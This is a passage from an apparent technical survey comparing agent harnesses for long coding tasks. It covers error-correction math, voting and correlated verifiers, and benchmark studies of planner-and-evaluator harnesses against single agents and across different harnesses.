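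The half-life model can account for repairs with a small change. If an agent repairs a share *g* of its otherwise fatal mistakes, only the remaining 1 − *g* end the attempt, so its half-life grows by a factor of 1 / (1 − *g*). Repairing 90% of them makes the half-life ten times longer, and repairing 99% makes it a hundred times longer. The horizon becomes infinite only if the share of mistakes the agent never repairs falls to zero. An agent that has written a misunderstanding into its tests won't repair that mistake, however long it works.

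Greenblatt's forecasts suggest that such mistakes will remain common. For software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, he expected a 50% horizon of years to decades by the end of 2026, but a 90% horizon closer to hours or days than to months. Under a constant hazard rate, a 50% horizon of one year would imply a 90% horizon of nearly two months. His forecast gap is much wider, which makes sense if agents can recover from almost anything on some projects and get stuck on others.

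### A million moves without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, took small steps and error correction to an extreme. Their system, MAKER, solved the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle that involves moving a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for 20 disks takes 1,048,575 moves, and a single wrong move counted as failure. An agent that gets 1 move in 1,000 wrong has practically no chance of succeeding in one pass. In earlier research, models attempting the whole puzzle alone did well with up to five or six disks, but their performance fell sharply beyond that.

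The researchers supplied the plan. They had each agent make exactly one move and put the full strategy in every prompt. If the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, the agent should move that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it should make the only legal move that doesn't move the smallest disk. The agent saw this rule, the previous move and the current position, and returned its move and the new position for the next agent. Models usually propose this strategy themselves when nobody gives them one, but the researchers wanted to test whether agents could carry out a plan, separately from whether they could think of it. Cognizant's summary of the work, *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), describes the result as "flawless execution of a known plan".

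To correct errors, MAKER asked for several answers to each step and accepted the first one to lead every other by *m* votes. If a correct answer with probability *p* competes against a single wrong alternative, it wins with probability

$$\frac{p^m}{p^m+(1-p)^m}$$

With *p* = 0.999 and a lead of three votes, a step goes wrong about once in a billion times, and the system solves the whole puzzle with a probability of about 0.999. With a lead of two, the probability of solving the puzzle falls to about 0.35. Before counting votes, the system also discarded any answer that was too long or in the wrong format, because such answers often came from confused reasoning. Answers longer than about 700 tokens (fragments of words) were wrong roughly 10% of the time.

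MAKER solved the puzzle without an error. A lead of three requires at least three answers per step, or more than 3.1 million in total, and the few steps that needed more votes added almost nothing to the cost. Using GPT-4.1 mini, a small model, saved thousands of dollars compared with the other commercial models the researchers considered. The necessary lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a task ten times longer costs only a little more than ten times as much. Giving each agent more moves is far more expensive, because two long answers agree only if both are right throughout. By the researchers' formula, with an error rate of 1 in 1,000, giving each agent 10,000 moves instead of one would raise the cost more than 10,000-fold.

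Voting is a weaker substitute for a verifier. MAKER didn't test whether moves were correct, so its method works only where the right answer is more common than any particular wrong one. It also uses more calls than a perfect check, with which MAKER would have needed about 1.05 million answers, plus the computation for checking them. Zhao and colleagues studied a family of tasks in which nothing later reveals an early error. They prove that, without feedback, the number of answers per step must grow with the logarithm of the task's length, and that a perfect check removes this growth.

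### Errors that repeat

The formulas assume that each try and each check is independent, but a model often repeats a mistake. MAKER's 10,241st step needed 18 rounds of voting, when most needed three. The position was written as a list for each peg, from the bottom disk to the top. In the published examples of wrong answers to this step, the model read one of these lists backwards and thought disk 14 was on top when disk 2 was. The right answer eventually won, but if the misreading had been slightly more common than the right reading, more votes would have made the wrong answer more likely to win.

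Repeated checks have the same problem. Under the independent model, a second check with the same rates would raise success over 100 steps from 0.31 to 0.88. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, calculates what happens if some wrong answers are consistently more likely than others to pass the verifier. In his example, half the answers are correct before checking, and each check accepts every correct answer and 30% of the wrong ones. The correlation between two verdicts on the same wrong answer is 0.3.

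| Checks an answer must pass | Accepted answers correct, if errors are independent | Accepted answers correct, if errors are correlated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.9% | 76.9% |
| 2 | 91.7% | 86.7% |
| 3 | 97.4% | 91.3% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 95.3% |
| 10 | 99.9994% | 98.2% |

After five checks, the true failure rate is 20 times what the independent calculation predicts. The wrong answers that survive the early checks are mostly those that are hard for the verifier to detect, so each further check catches a smaller share of them. If the verifier can never catch some kinds of error, accuracy eventually stops rising. An agent with *p* = 0.9 whose verifier can't catch 5% of its errors has at most about a 0.57 chance of success over 100 steps, even with unlimited checks.

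As a remedy, Han recommends a different kind of check, such as running the program or using a model from another family. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) reports that adding judges of the same kind can make them more likely to accept wrong answers when they tend to miss the same errors. The paper also finds that stronger models' wrong answers pass a fixed check more often, so a harness needs a new estimate of *b* whenever its model changes.

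### Steps beyond the model, and plans that are wrong

An average success rate can include steps that the agent always fails. Suppose that *p* is 0.9 across a 100-step job because the agent always succeeds on 90 steps and always fails on the other ten. Three tries per step would raise the job's chance of success to 0.90 if each try had an independent 0.9 chance of success, but here the chance stays at zero. METR's repeated runs show a milder version of this pattern. According to an analysis that Ruiqi Zhao cites, a model's runs on a given task either all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent.

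A harness can respond to a hard step by breaking it into smaller ones, returning an error message that changes what the agent tries next, or switching to a stronger model. Otherwise it should stop. *Give Up to Get More* (2026) argues for moving attempts from hopeless problems to ones the model can solve. This also means the model generates less text, because correct answers were shorter than incorrect ones in every set of problems the paper examined.

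The plan can also be wrong, in which case even perfect execution produces the wrong result. If 80% of plans are right and nothing corrects the others, at most 80% of attempts can succeed. A harness can reduce this risk by revising the plan as evidence comes in and by testing the result against the user's request instead of the plan. On research tasks that required several tools, the planner in Dastidar's system changed its plan about 38% of the time, mostly because a source had failed.

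Meyerson and colleagues also had agents produce the plan. Some agents proposed ways to split a multiplication into two simpler problems, others voted on the proposals, and the system repeated this for each part. It solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with six-digit numbers. This is encouraging, but multiplication has a single right answer and well-known ways to split it up, and the researchers leave open which kinds of work are hard to divide.

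### When a project is more than its tasks

Steve Newman, who helped create the program that became Google Docs, objects to dividing a project into separate steps at all. In Second Thoughts' *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks*, he argues that a programmer who finishes a subtask may have not only written code but also learned something about the data, found a convenient way to test similar code, or got a small hint that the overall approach is wrong. Twenty such hints might lead to a new design. If separate agents do the subtasks and lose their memories afterwards, no agent can put the hints together.

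Newman also disputes the claim that an agent able to plan and to notice and correct errors can apply the same skills to ever larger projects. Three people built the first version of Google Docs in about four months, fixing problems as they arose and keeping the whole system in their heads. His later company, Scalyr, spent about 100 person-years on a system for analysing computer logs. Engineers there could not have kept fixing faults one by one, and had to find a single change that removed a whole category of them. The company also had to decide what the product was for after it lost its largest customer. Newman thinks the habits that worked on the small project would often have done harm on the large one.

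External notes partly address this objection. A progress file or a log of failed approaches can pass a discovery from one agent to the next, and a planner that reads all the test reports could notice that several faults have the same cause. But an agent has to recognise that something is worth writing down, and the small hints Newman describes may not seem important until there are many of them. The objection also matters more for some kinds of software than others. Greenblatt observes that a lot of software consists of many different things that just need doing, which suits step-by-step work, but that systems spread across many computers and algorithm-heavy software are much harder to build that way.

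In terms of the formula, Newman argues that *p* at one step depends on what the agent learned at earlier ones, and that nobody can list the steps at the start. The calculation is therefore most convincing for jobs such as translating a program into another language, where the parts are known and each has a clear test, and much less convincing for deciding what to build.

### Better attempts and more attempts

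A harness can raise its score by making each attempt more likely to succeed or by making more attempts. If a plain agent solves a task 30% of the time, three independent attempts have a 66% chance (1 − 0.7<sup>3</sup>) of including at least one success. Each attempt still has only a 30% chance, and the user benefits only if something can pick out the successful one. A single attempt becomes more likely to succeed when a check catches an error partway through and the agent repairs it.

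A published score can mix single attempts on some tasks with the best of several attempts on others. Dastidar corrects one such score, an earlier company report of 77.6% on GAIA, a benchmark of research tasks that need several tools. The system scored 75.2% with one attempt and 83.0% with the best of several. *Bounded Loops* makes a similar criticism about retries inside an attempt, which most reliability figures leave out even though they change what the figure means.

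Plans and verifiers also use extra resources, so a fair comparison gives the plain agent the same amount. Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra on 70 chains of 16 linked mathematics problems. When it worked one problem at a time with a check after each, it got all 70 final answers right, compared with 65 when it answered a whole chain in one call. But the checked version also took in about two and a half times as much text, and the experiment doesn't show how the single-call version would have done with a second attempt.

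An equal-budget comparison should hold these things fixed:

- the model and its settings, the tasks, and the tools the agent can use;
- the total spending, including the planner, the verifier and any work that the harness throws away;
- the time limit, if the harness can run several agents at once;
- the number of results submitted for scoring, and the method of choosing among them;
- access to the hidden tests, since even a "pass" or "fail" from them is oracle feedback.

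If a harness with a plan and a verifier uses three times as much compute as a single-context run, for example, researchers can compare it fairly with three single-context runs from which the same verifier chooses, or with one single-context run that may continue until it has used the same amount. They can isolate the value of the feedback by comparing retries that include the verifier's report with the same number of retries that don't. They also need to run each set-up more than once.

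## How much better do such harnesses do than one agent working in a single context?

In direct comparisons on large builds, harnesses with a plan and a verifier have produced clearly better software than a single agent, but they have usually cost several times as much. In the comparison with the closest to equal spending, which was on building video games, the harness scored about 7 points higher on a 100-point scale.

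### The retro game maker

In *Harness design for long-running application development*, Rajasekaran (2026) gave the same one-sentence request for the retro game maker described earlier to a single agent and to Anthropic's harness with a planner, a generator and an evaluator. Both used Claude Opus 4.5. The single agent took 20 minutes and cost $9. The harness took six hours and cost $200, about 22 times as much.

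The single agent's program looked plausible at first. In play mode, the screen showed characters, a score and a health display, but Prabaker and Wilson report that the arrow keys and space bar did nothing. The code meant to connect the characters to the running game was broken, and nothing on the screen showed where the fault was.

In the harness's version, Rajasekaran could move a character and play. The program also had a better editor for sprites, the small images used for characters and objects, and could generate levels from a written request. But the character overlapped a platform after jumping onto it, and a wall too high to jump over blocked the way through a level. Like the single agent's version, the program also didn't make clear that the user should create sprites before filling a level.

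This comparison covers one request, with one run of each set-up, and Rajasekaran, who built the harness, judged the results. Rajasekaran had also adjusted the evaluator over several rounds until its judgements seemed reasonable. The two set-ups built slightly different products, because the planner had added features such as sound, music and shareable games. The better layout and richer editors are therefore weak evidence for the harness, but the unresponsive arrow keys are stronger evidence because anyone who pressed one would notice the fault.

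The comparison also doesn't show what the single agent could have done with $200. If one run in ten produced a game that responds to the keys, 22 independent runs would have a 90% chance of producing at least one, and somebody could find it by trying each game for a minute. Rajasekaran doesn't report any repeated runs, or sending the single agent a second message about the arrow keys. Prabaker and Wilson present the harness as an expensive experiment and don't recommend it as the default way to build an application.

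### Harness-of-Harness on three benchmarks

Yan and colleagues tested Harness-of-Harness, their planner, developer and tester loop, on many more tasks. For three pairs of coding agent and model, they compared three rounds of the loop with one ordinary run of the same agent.

The tasks came from three benchmarks. In GameCraft-Bench, agents build complete games in the Godot game engine, and the researchers used 45 of its 140 tasks. FrontierSWE has large engineering and research tasks, such as rewriting git in another programming language, and they used 15 of its 17. In ProgramBench, the agent gets a compiled program and its documentation and has to write code that behaves the same way. The developers and testers never saw the benchmarks' hidden tests or scores, so these results don't rely on oracle feedback.

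| Agent and model | GameCraft-Bench, score out of 100 | FrontierSWE, relative win rate | ProgramBench, average share of hidden tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 49.6 → 71.5 | 44% → 71% | 60.4% → 66.5% |
| OpenCode with DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 26.9 → 49.0 | 25% → 44% | 45.3% → 57.6% |
| Pi with MiniMax-M3 | 42.2 → 58.8 | 35% → 64% | 35.8% → 52.7% |

The gains are 16.6 to 22.1 points on GameCraft-Bench, 19 to 29 on FrontierSWE and 6.1 to 16.9 on ProgramBench. The best reason to take them seriously is that they are consistent across three models from different companies.

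The FrontierSWE figures show how often a set-up beat the others in a pool of 12, not the share of tasks it solved. The pool contained the three pairs, each with no loops and with one, two and three. A set-up's figure therefore depends on its competitors. Codex after three loops had a win rate of 71% in that pool, but 39% in one that contained only the plain Codex run and the versions after each of ten loops. The calculation also gives equal weight to the benchmark's three categories, so two research tasks count as much as nine performance tasks. The benchmark's own average rewards rose from 0.31 to 0.54 for Codex and from 0.26 to 0.55 for Pi, but only from 0.23 to 0.31 for OpenCode.

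In the ten-loop experiment, the win rate rose from 27.3% for plain Codex to a peak of 76% after the ninth loop, then fell to 72.7% after the tenth. (The paper's introduction gives the starting figure as 22%, but 27.3% matches the improvement reported in its analysis.) Later versions usually beat earlier ones, so the loop was still improving the software after three rounds, though the win rate doesn't show by how much.

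GameCraft-Bench's scoring also suits this harness, which has to add something in every loop. A game that doesn't run scores zero. For one that does, content and artwork each make up 35% of the score, while game mechanics and the clarity of what is on screen each make up 15%. Still, all four parts of the score rose for every pair, by 11 to 35 points.

Yan and colleagues ran each set-up only once per task, and scores for individual games varied a lot between set-ups. With Codex, a visual novel called Arcane Academy scored 59 after the plain run, 38 after one loop and 71 after three. Averaging over 45 games smooths out much of this variation, but without reruns we can't tell how much the averages would vary.

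### A baseline with a similar budget

Three loops use more computing than one ordinary run, so for GameCraft-Bench with Codex, Yan and colleagues also let the plain agent continue by sending it the message "Continue developing and testing the current game" after each pass.

| Development passes | Plain agent | Tokens per task | Harness-of-Harness | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.6 | 2.6 million | 59.7 | 2.9 million |
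| 2 | 55.0 | 4.6 million | 64.8 | 5.7 million |
| 3 | 58.2 | 6.3 million | 71.5 | 8.4 million |

With the same number of passes, the harness always used more tokens than the plain agent. The fairest comparison is between two loops of the harness and three passes of the plain agent, where the harness scored 6.6 points higher with about 10% fewer tokens. Even one loop scored slightly higher than three plain passes, with less than half the tokens.

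The harness has a real advantage, but much of it appears before the verifier can have had any effect. The planner has no test report to read in the first loop, so the 10-point lead after that loop must come from something else, such as the planner's document or the instructions telling the developer to test each change. After the first pass, the plain agent gained about 2.3 points per additional million tokens and the harness about 2.1. The harness's later loops therefore weren't obviously a more efficient use of tokens than asking the plain agent to continue, although the harness started from a better game, which may be harder to improve.

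The pattern differs between models. OpenCode with DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained less than 2 points in its first loop on GameCraft-Bench and 20 in the next two. On ProgramBench, all three pairs made at least three-quarters of their final gain in the first loop. The researchers ran no budget-matched baseline on ProgramBench or FrontierSWE, or with the other two models, so we can't tell how much of those gains the plain agents could have matched by continuing.

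### LangChain's check before finishing

*Improving Deep Agents with harness engineering* (Trivedy, 2026) reports that LangChain raised its coding agent's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 52.8% to 66.5% by changing only the harness around GPT-5.2-Codex. The agent solved about 12 more of the benchmark's 89 tasks.

The engineers used agents to analyse records of earlier runs, looked for repeated failures and changed the harness in response. The most common failure was the one mentioned earlier, in which an agent reread its code and stopped without running it. They made several changes:

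- The prompt told the agent to plan, build, test and fix, and to compare the result with what the task asked for instead of with its own code.
- When the agent tried to finish, the harness stopped it and reminded it to check its work against the task.
- At the start, the harness gave the agent a map of the nearby folders and looked for installed tools such as Python.
- The agent received warnings about the time remaining.
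- If it kept editing the same file, the harness suggested that it reconsider its approach. In some earlier runs, the agent had tried more than ten small variations of something that didn't work.
- The model used the most reasoning for planning and checking, and somewhat less for building.

Trivedy emphasizes testing most, which fits the failures the engineers saw. The harness had no separate judge. The reminder made the agent look at its work again before stopping, but it couldn't reject bad work.

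The experiment doesn't show how much the reminder contributed, because LangChain didn't report results with each change removed in turn. Some of the gain may have come from choosing a better reasoning setting rather than from checking. Terminal-Bench limits the time for each task, and the agent often ran out of time when it used the highest reasoning setting throughout. As a result, it scored 53.9%, compared with 63.6% at the next setting down.

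LangChain also developed the harness on the 89 tasks it used for the final score. Trivedy warns that changes can fit one task too closely and make others worse. Testing on unseen tasks would have shown whether this happened. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 59.6% with an earlier version of the harness, which the engineers hadn't tuned for it. The full 13.7 points are therefore best read as what a team can gain by tuning a harness to one model and one benchmark.

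### How much of the problem is the context window?

If a single agent fails because its conversation grows too long, a harness could help just by keeping the conversation within the limit. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured this effect separately in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*. They built a simple harness and changed how it handled old text while keeping its main loop the same. They tested four models with downloadable weights, three sizes of Nemotron-3 and one Mistral model, with context windows of 32,000, 64,000, 96,000 and 128,000 tokens.

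In the baseline, the run ended with an error when the conversation no longer fitted in the context window. The other four versions made room by replacing old command output with short placeholders, summarising old messages, or using a combination of methods. Every version used the same kind of plan, so having a plan can't explain any differences between them.

| Context window | Baseline runs that overflowed, SWE-bench Verified | Gain from managing context, SWE-bench Verified | Gain from managing context, Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
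|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 tokens | 78.7% | 35.7 points | 9.5 points |
| 64,000 tokens | | 15.9 points | 7.5 points |
| 96,000 tokens | | 5.5 points | 4.8 points |
| 128,000 tokens | 8.7% | 2.7 points | 2.8 points |

None of the runs with context management overflowed the context window. With the smallest window, most baseline runs on SWE-bench Verified ended while the agent was still looking for the code it had to change. In these baseline runs, the largest Nemotron model solved only 6.4% of the tasks, fewer than the smallest model, which solved 9.4%. With context management and the same window, the largest model solved 51% to 58%. With the largest window, it solved 59.8% without context management and 65% to 67% with it.

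Fan and colleagues also examined the agents' steps and found that managing context mostly let them work for longer without changing how they worked. The choice of context-management method made little difference to accuracy. One version saved the removed text so that agents could retrieve it later, but they seldom did, and this version was no more accurate than simply removing the text.

The 35.7-point gain therefore comes from avoiding a crash. Codex and Claude Code can compact the conversation when the window fills up instead of stopping, so few people using such agents should expect a gain that large from a more elaborate harness. Compaction still hurts performance, however. On SWE-bench Verified, the version that combined all the methods solved an average of 46% of the tasks with the smallest window and 51% with the largest.

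These tasks are also fairly small. A window of 128,000 tokens was enough for more than 90% of the SWE-bench runs, but a job lasting many hours can fill a much larger one. The study had only one run per task and no closed models, and many of the smaller differences it found on Terminal-Bench could be due to chance.

### Would a single agent use a larger budget?

Comparisons often allow a single agent less computation than the harness, but allowing it more doesn't help if it stops early. *RHO* (2026) gave coding agents unlimited turns and full access to their tools to write programs for seven simulated robot tasks. They stopped and submitted programs that succeeded in only 13% to 30% of tests on held-out cases. RHO's system repeatedly had an agent revise the programs and selected among the results. Its final version succeeded in 490 of 700 trials, compared with 210 for a single run of Codex.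 The system ran the agent many more times, so this doesn't show that it was more efficient.

Forcing an agent to continue isn't enough either. *LoopsBench* (2026) compared four ways of keeping agents at work on long coding tasks. The Ralph loop, which starts a new run for whatever remains to be done, solved 7.8% of the tasks, while a Claude feature that gives parts of the job to separate workers solved 24.1%. The Claude feature also filled or renewed its context about 98 times per run, compared with 13 for the Ralph loop, which suggests it did far more work. In all four systems, later changes sometimes broke things that had worked.

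A harness can add almost nothing on tasks that agents can already do. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) tested agents on 100 tasks that required proofs about software in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Plain agents solved between 93 and 100 of them. The harness raised Claude Fable 5 from 96 to 100 and Claude Opus 5 from 99 to 100. Under stricter rules about what a proof could assume, the harness raised Opus 5 from 87 to 89 and solved one task that the plain agent had failed in eight separate attempts. This suggests that improving each attempt can help more than making additional attempts, though the evidence is only one task.

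### What the extra money pays for

The cost of a harnessed run depends heavily on what the plain agent would have done instead.

| Comparison | Plain run | With the harness | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retro game maker, Opus 4.5 | $9 | $200 | 22 |
| GameCraft-Bench, Codex with three loops | 2.6 million tokens | 8.4 million tokens | 3.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified, largest Nemotron, 32,000-token window | $0.26 per task | $1.25 to $2.70 per task | 5 to 10 |
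| The same with a 128,000-token window | $2.08 per task | $2.33 to $2.64 per task | 1.1 to 1.3 |

With the small window, the Nemotron runs without context management cost less than those with summaries, mainly because they crashed. Dividing the cost by the share of tasks solved gives about $4 per solved task without context management and $2 with summaries.

Evaluating the work costs little compared with redoing it. After Opus 4.6 came out, Rajasekaran used a simplified version of the harness to build a music-production program for $124.70. The planner cost $0.46 and three rounds of evaluation cost $10.39. Almost all the rest was spent on building, including $42.77 for the two rounds of work that followed the evaluator's reports. Evaluation and the repairs it led to made up about 43% of the bill.

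The money paid for some necessary repairs. The evaluator found that the user couldn't move clips of music along the timeline and that the record button didn't capture any sound. But Rajasekaran doesn't report a single-agent version of this program, so we can't tell how much better the result was. The evaluator also couldn't hear, and Prabaker and Wilson say the program worked well but the music was poor.

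Rajasekaran concludes that an evaluator is worth its cost when the model can't reliably do a task alone. Opus 4.6 could reliably do more tasks alone, and on those the evaluator became an unnecessary expense.

### Context, checking or spending?

The context limit probably explains little of the difference in the game-maker comparison. The single agent stopped after 20 minutes, and Anthropic says the harness ran as one continuous session with automatic compaction, which a single agent can also use.

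Harness-of-Harness offers the best chance to separate the other causes, because Yan and colleagues also ran three loops in which the tester still examined each game but the planner never saw the report. Placing that result between the plain agent and the full harness splits the 22-point gain for Codex on GameCraft-Bench into three parts:

| Set-up | Score | Tokens per task | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
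| Plain agent, one pass | 49.6 | 2.6 million | |
| Plain agent, three passes | 58.2 | 6.3 million | 8.7 |
| Three loops, planner doesn't see the test reports | 65.2 | 7.5 million | 7.0 |
| Three loops, full harness | 71.5 | 8.4 million | 6.3 |

About 40% of the gain came from letting the agent work for longer. Another 30% or so came from the planner and the instructions to the developer, and slightly less from giving the planner the tester's findings. This division is rough because each step also used more tokens than the one before. Part of the gain from the planner and instructions may also come from checking, because the harness told the developer to test its own changes. The full harness beat the version without test reports on all 45 games, which is surprisingly consistent for single runs whose scores otherwise varied so much.

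LangChain's result can't be divided in this way, because LangChain added more checking but also helped the agent make better use of a fixed time limit and gave it more information about the computer it was working on. In the game-maker comparison, planning, checking and a budget 22 times larger all changed at once. The evaluator's reports show that checking fixed particular faults, such as a delete key that didn't work, but a single agent with another $191 might have fixed them too.

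## Why does swapping one harness for another often leave benchmark scores unchanged?

When researchers keep the model fixed and swap one ready-made coding harness for another, the pass rate often changes no more than it would if they reran the first harness. Liu and Han (2026) measured this in *What Does a Harness Buy?* by running seven models in three harnesses that people use for real work: Claude Code, the open-source OpenCode, and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness that gives the model only a command line and never shortens the conversation. They also reran every model to measure how much the pass rate varies by chance.

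They expected the harness to matter most on the hardest tasks, so they started with the 45 in SWE-bench Verified that would take a skilled person more than an hour. The table gives the number of tasks passed in each run.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 37 | 38 | 36, 37 and 36 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 21 and 20 | 27 and 27 | 24 and 23 |
| HY4-Preview | 26 and 24 | 21 and 24 | 23 and 24 |
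| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 22 | 19 | 21 and 23 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 20 and 18 | 18 and 18 | 22 and 19 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 17 and 18 | 17 and 14 | 19 and 20 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 15 and 13 | 11 and 11 | 11 and 10 |

(Technical faults left only 43 and 44 tasks in two of the Qwen3.8-27B runs, those with 19 and 14 passes.)

Each harness outscored the others with two of the seven models, and Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent tied on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The harnesses' average scores across all seven models were within 1.5 points of each other.

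Liu and Han also ran four of the models on 445 easier tasks, enough to detect smaller differences. In eight of the twelve pairwise comparisons between harnesses, the results ruled out a gap of more than 5 points. Scores with Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points on average, even though Claude Code sends the model about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every step, compared with about 800 for mini-SWE-agent.

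Harnesses with similar average scores could still succeed on different tasks, so Liu and Han also counted how many individual results changed between runs. On the hard tasks, rerunning the same setup changed a median of 13% of results, and so did switching harnesses. Switching models changed 26%. They found no sign that any harness reliably succeeded on particular tasks where others failed. For the two Qwen models, they looked at tasks where exactly one of two harnesses succeeded in each run. The same harness succeeded both times in five cases, and a different one did in seven.

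### Exceptions that depend on the model

Some differences were too large to dismiss. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two harnesses on the 445 easier tasks. The likely cause is a limit on the length of a single response. When a response reaches the limit, Claude Code prompts the model to continue, but OpenCode doesn't. Thirty-four of OpenCode's attempts ended this way, and all but one failed. When Liu and Han raised the limit and reran the affected tasks, passes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146 attempts. That fits their explanation, though the increase could be due to chance.

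With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode was the best of the three on the hard tasks, 14 points ahead of mini-SWE-agent over two runs. On the easier tasks, the two harnesses were less than 2 points apart with the same model. A team that tested only one model on one set of tasks could have concluded that OpenCode was the best or the worst harness, depending on the model and tasks it chose.

The effect on cost also depended on the model. With GLM-5.3-Flash on the hard tasks, Claude Code cost three to four times as much per attempt as OpenCode. It passed 41 of 90 attempts and OpenCode passed 36, a difference that could be due to chance. With Opus 5.5, the most expensive harness cost only 8% more than the cheapest. Sending less text per step didn't always save money. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent, the lightest harness, used the most tokens because it took 141 steps to Claude Code's 104 and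 sent the growing conversation again at each step.

### Other comparisons with small gaps

In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models on 50 command-line tasks in three open-source harnesses, OpenCode, Goose and OpenHands. With the same model, pass rates differed by 0 to 8 percentage points between harnesses, and only the 8-point gap came close to statistical significance. OpenHands has explicit verification steps, yet its pass rate matched OpenCode's with both models.

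With one of the models, OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose (1.15 million compared with 28,000). The Goose figure seems too low, because it works out at about 750 tokens per turn, which is hard to believe for a harness that resends the conversation every time. Vats and Golev list differences in how harnesses count tokens as a possible cause. The ratio between OpenCode and OpenHands was less than two.

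A larger study of three models with downloadable weights is part of *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), a corrected version of a benchmark of longer coding tasks. Each model attempted all 642 tasks in mini-SWE-agent, OpenCode and a third harness called Pi. Dan and colleagues then calculated how much of the variation between success and failure each factor explained:

| Source of variation | Share |
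|---|---|
| The task | 31.7% |
| The model | 2.7% |
| The harness | 0.3% |
| Particular pairings of model and harness | 0.4% |
| Remaining variation between runs on a task | 65.0% |

The harness explained about a ninth as much of the variation in scores as the model did, but neither could change the scores much. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solved at least 95% of the tasks in every harness, and a benchmark that models can almost complete won't measure much of what a better harness could add. The third model, Inkling, solved fewer tasks and varied more, from 84.1% in Pi to 91.6% in OpenCode.

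In February 2026, METR checked whether its own fairly simple harnesses were causing it to underestimate models' time horizons. It compared them with Claude Code and Codex, which their makers have tuned for their own models. METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in a basic loop. It ran GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe, a METR harness in which several copies of the model propose each action and others rate the proposals. When METR repeatedly resampled the results to estimate the uncertainty, Claude Code beat the basic loop in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

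The commercial products may have been at a disadvantage because they are designed for a person to check in. GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering further help, although there was no user to reply. Claude Code also seemed to need more tokens than METR had allowed, but quadrupling its token budget barely changed the estimate.

The same pattern appears outside coding. *BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker et al., 2026) tested agents on spreadsheets, slides and reports of the kind junior investment bankers prepare. The tasks took bankers five hours on average. Averaged over three runs, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 52.9 to 53.2 out of 100 across the harnesses Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands, and GPT-5.2 scored 54.5 to 56.7. With GPT-5.2, the slowest harness took about 80% longer than the fastest and scored the lowest.

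### Where the harness made a large difference

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue almost the opposite in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*. They argue that on long tasks, with models of similar strength, the harness often affects the score more than the model does. On one public leaderboard, six leading models scored within 4.9 points of each other in a standard harness. Moving one of them, Opus 4.5, to Claude Code raised its score by 9.5 points, from 45.9% to 55.4%.

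They also ran an experiment on 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks, with three harnesses they designed to differ. The minimal one kept the whole conversation and had no system for retrying failed commands. The second shortened the conversation, simplified the tools and retried after certain errors. The third added regular self-checks, checks on the output and a way to return to an earlier state.

| Model | Minimal | Better context and error handling | With checking and recovery |
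|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

Scores rose by 8.5 to 13 points from the first harness to the third, while models in the same harness differed by at most 5 points. Zhang, Xu and colleagues ran every combination of model and harness twice, and no score changed by more than one point, much less variation than in Liu and Han's reruns.

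The scores are surprisingly low, though. In Liu and Han's results, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a small model that they ran on their own computers, solved about 67% of nearly the whole benchmark in mini-SWE-agent. GPT-5.4 didn't reach that level in any of the three experimental harnesses. All three stopped the agent after 50 steps and limited each response to 4,096 tokens. The records show that agents in the minimal harness often ran out of steps after finding a plausible fix. Under such limits, a harness that wastes fewer steps has a larger advantage than it would in normal use. The experiment is still good evidence that a poor harness can hold a model back, but it is weaker evidence about the choice between good ones.

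The best-known case of a large difference is from CORE-Bench, where an agent receives the code and data from a scientific paper, gets the code running and answers questions about the results. In December 2025, the benchmark's developers reported in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* that Opus 4.5 scored 42% in their standard harness, CORE-Agent, and 78% in Claude Code. They then found faults in nine tasks, and correcting these raised the Claude Code score to 95%. Opus 4.1, an earlier model, scored almost 10 points higher in CORE-Agent than in Claude Code.

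The developers later corrected more of the tasks and compared the harnesses again. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, report these results on 39 tasks:

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code or Codex | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 82.1% | 89.7% | 82.1% |
| Opus 4.6 | 100% | 92.3% | 82.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.3% | 94.9% | 84.6% |

The gap between Claude Code and CORE-Agent for Opus 4.5 shrank from 36 points to less than 8, or three tasks. Part of the remaining gap may come from a reasoning setting that was on in Claude Code and off in CORE-Agent. For Opus 4.6, the order of the two harnesses reversed. But GPT-5.4 scored 44 points lower in CORE-Agent than in Codex at the same reasoning setting, a difference far too large to be chance.

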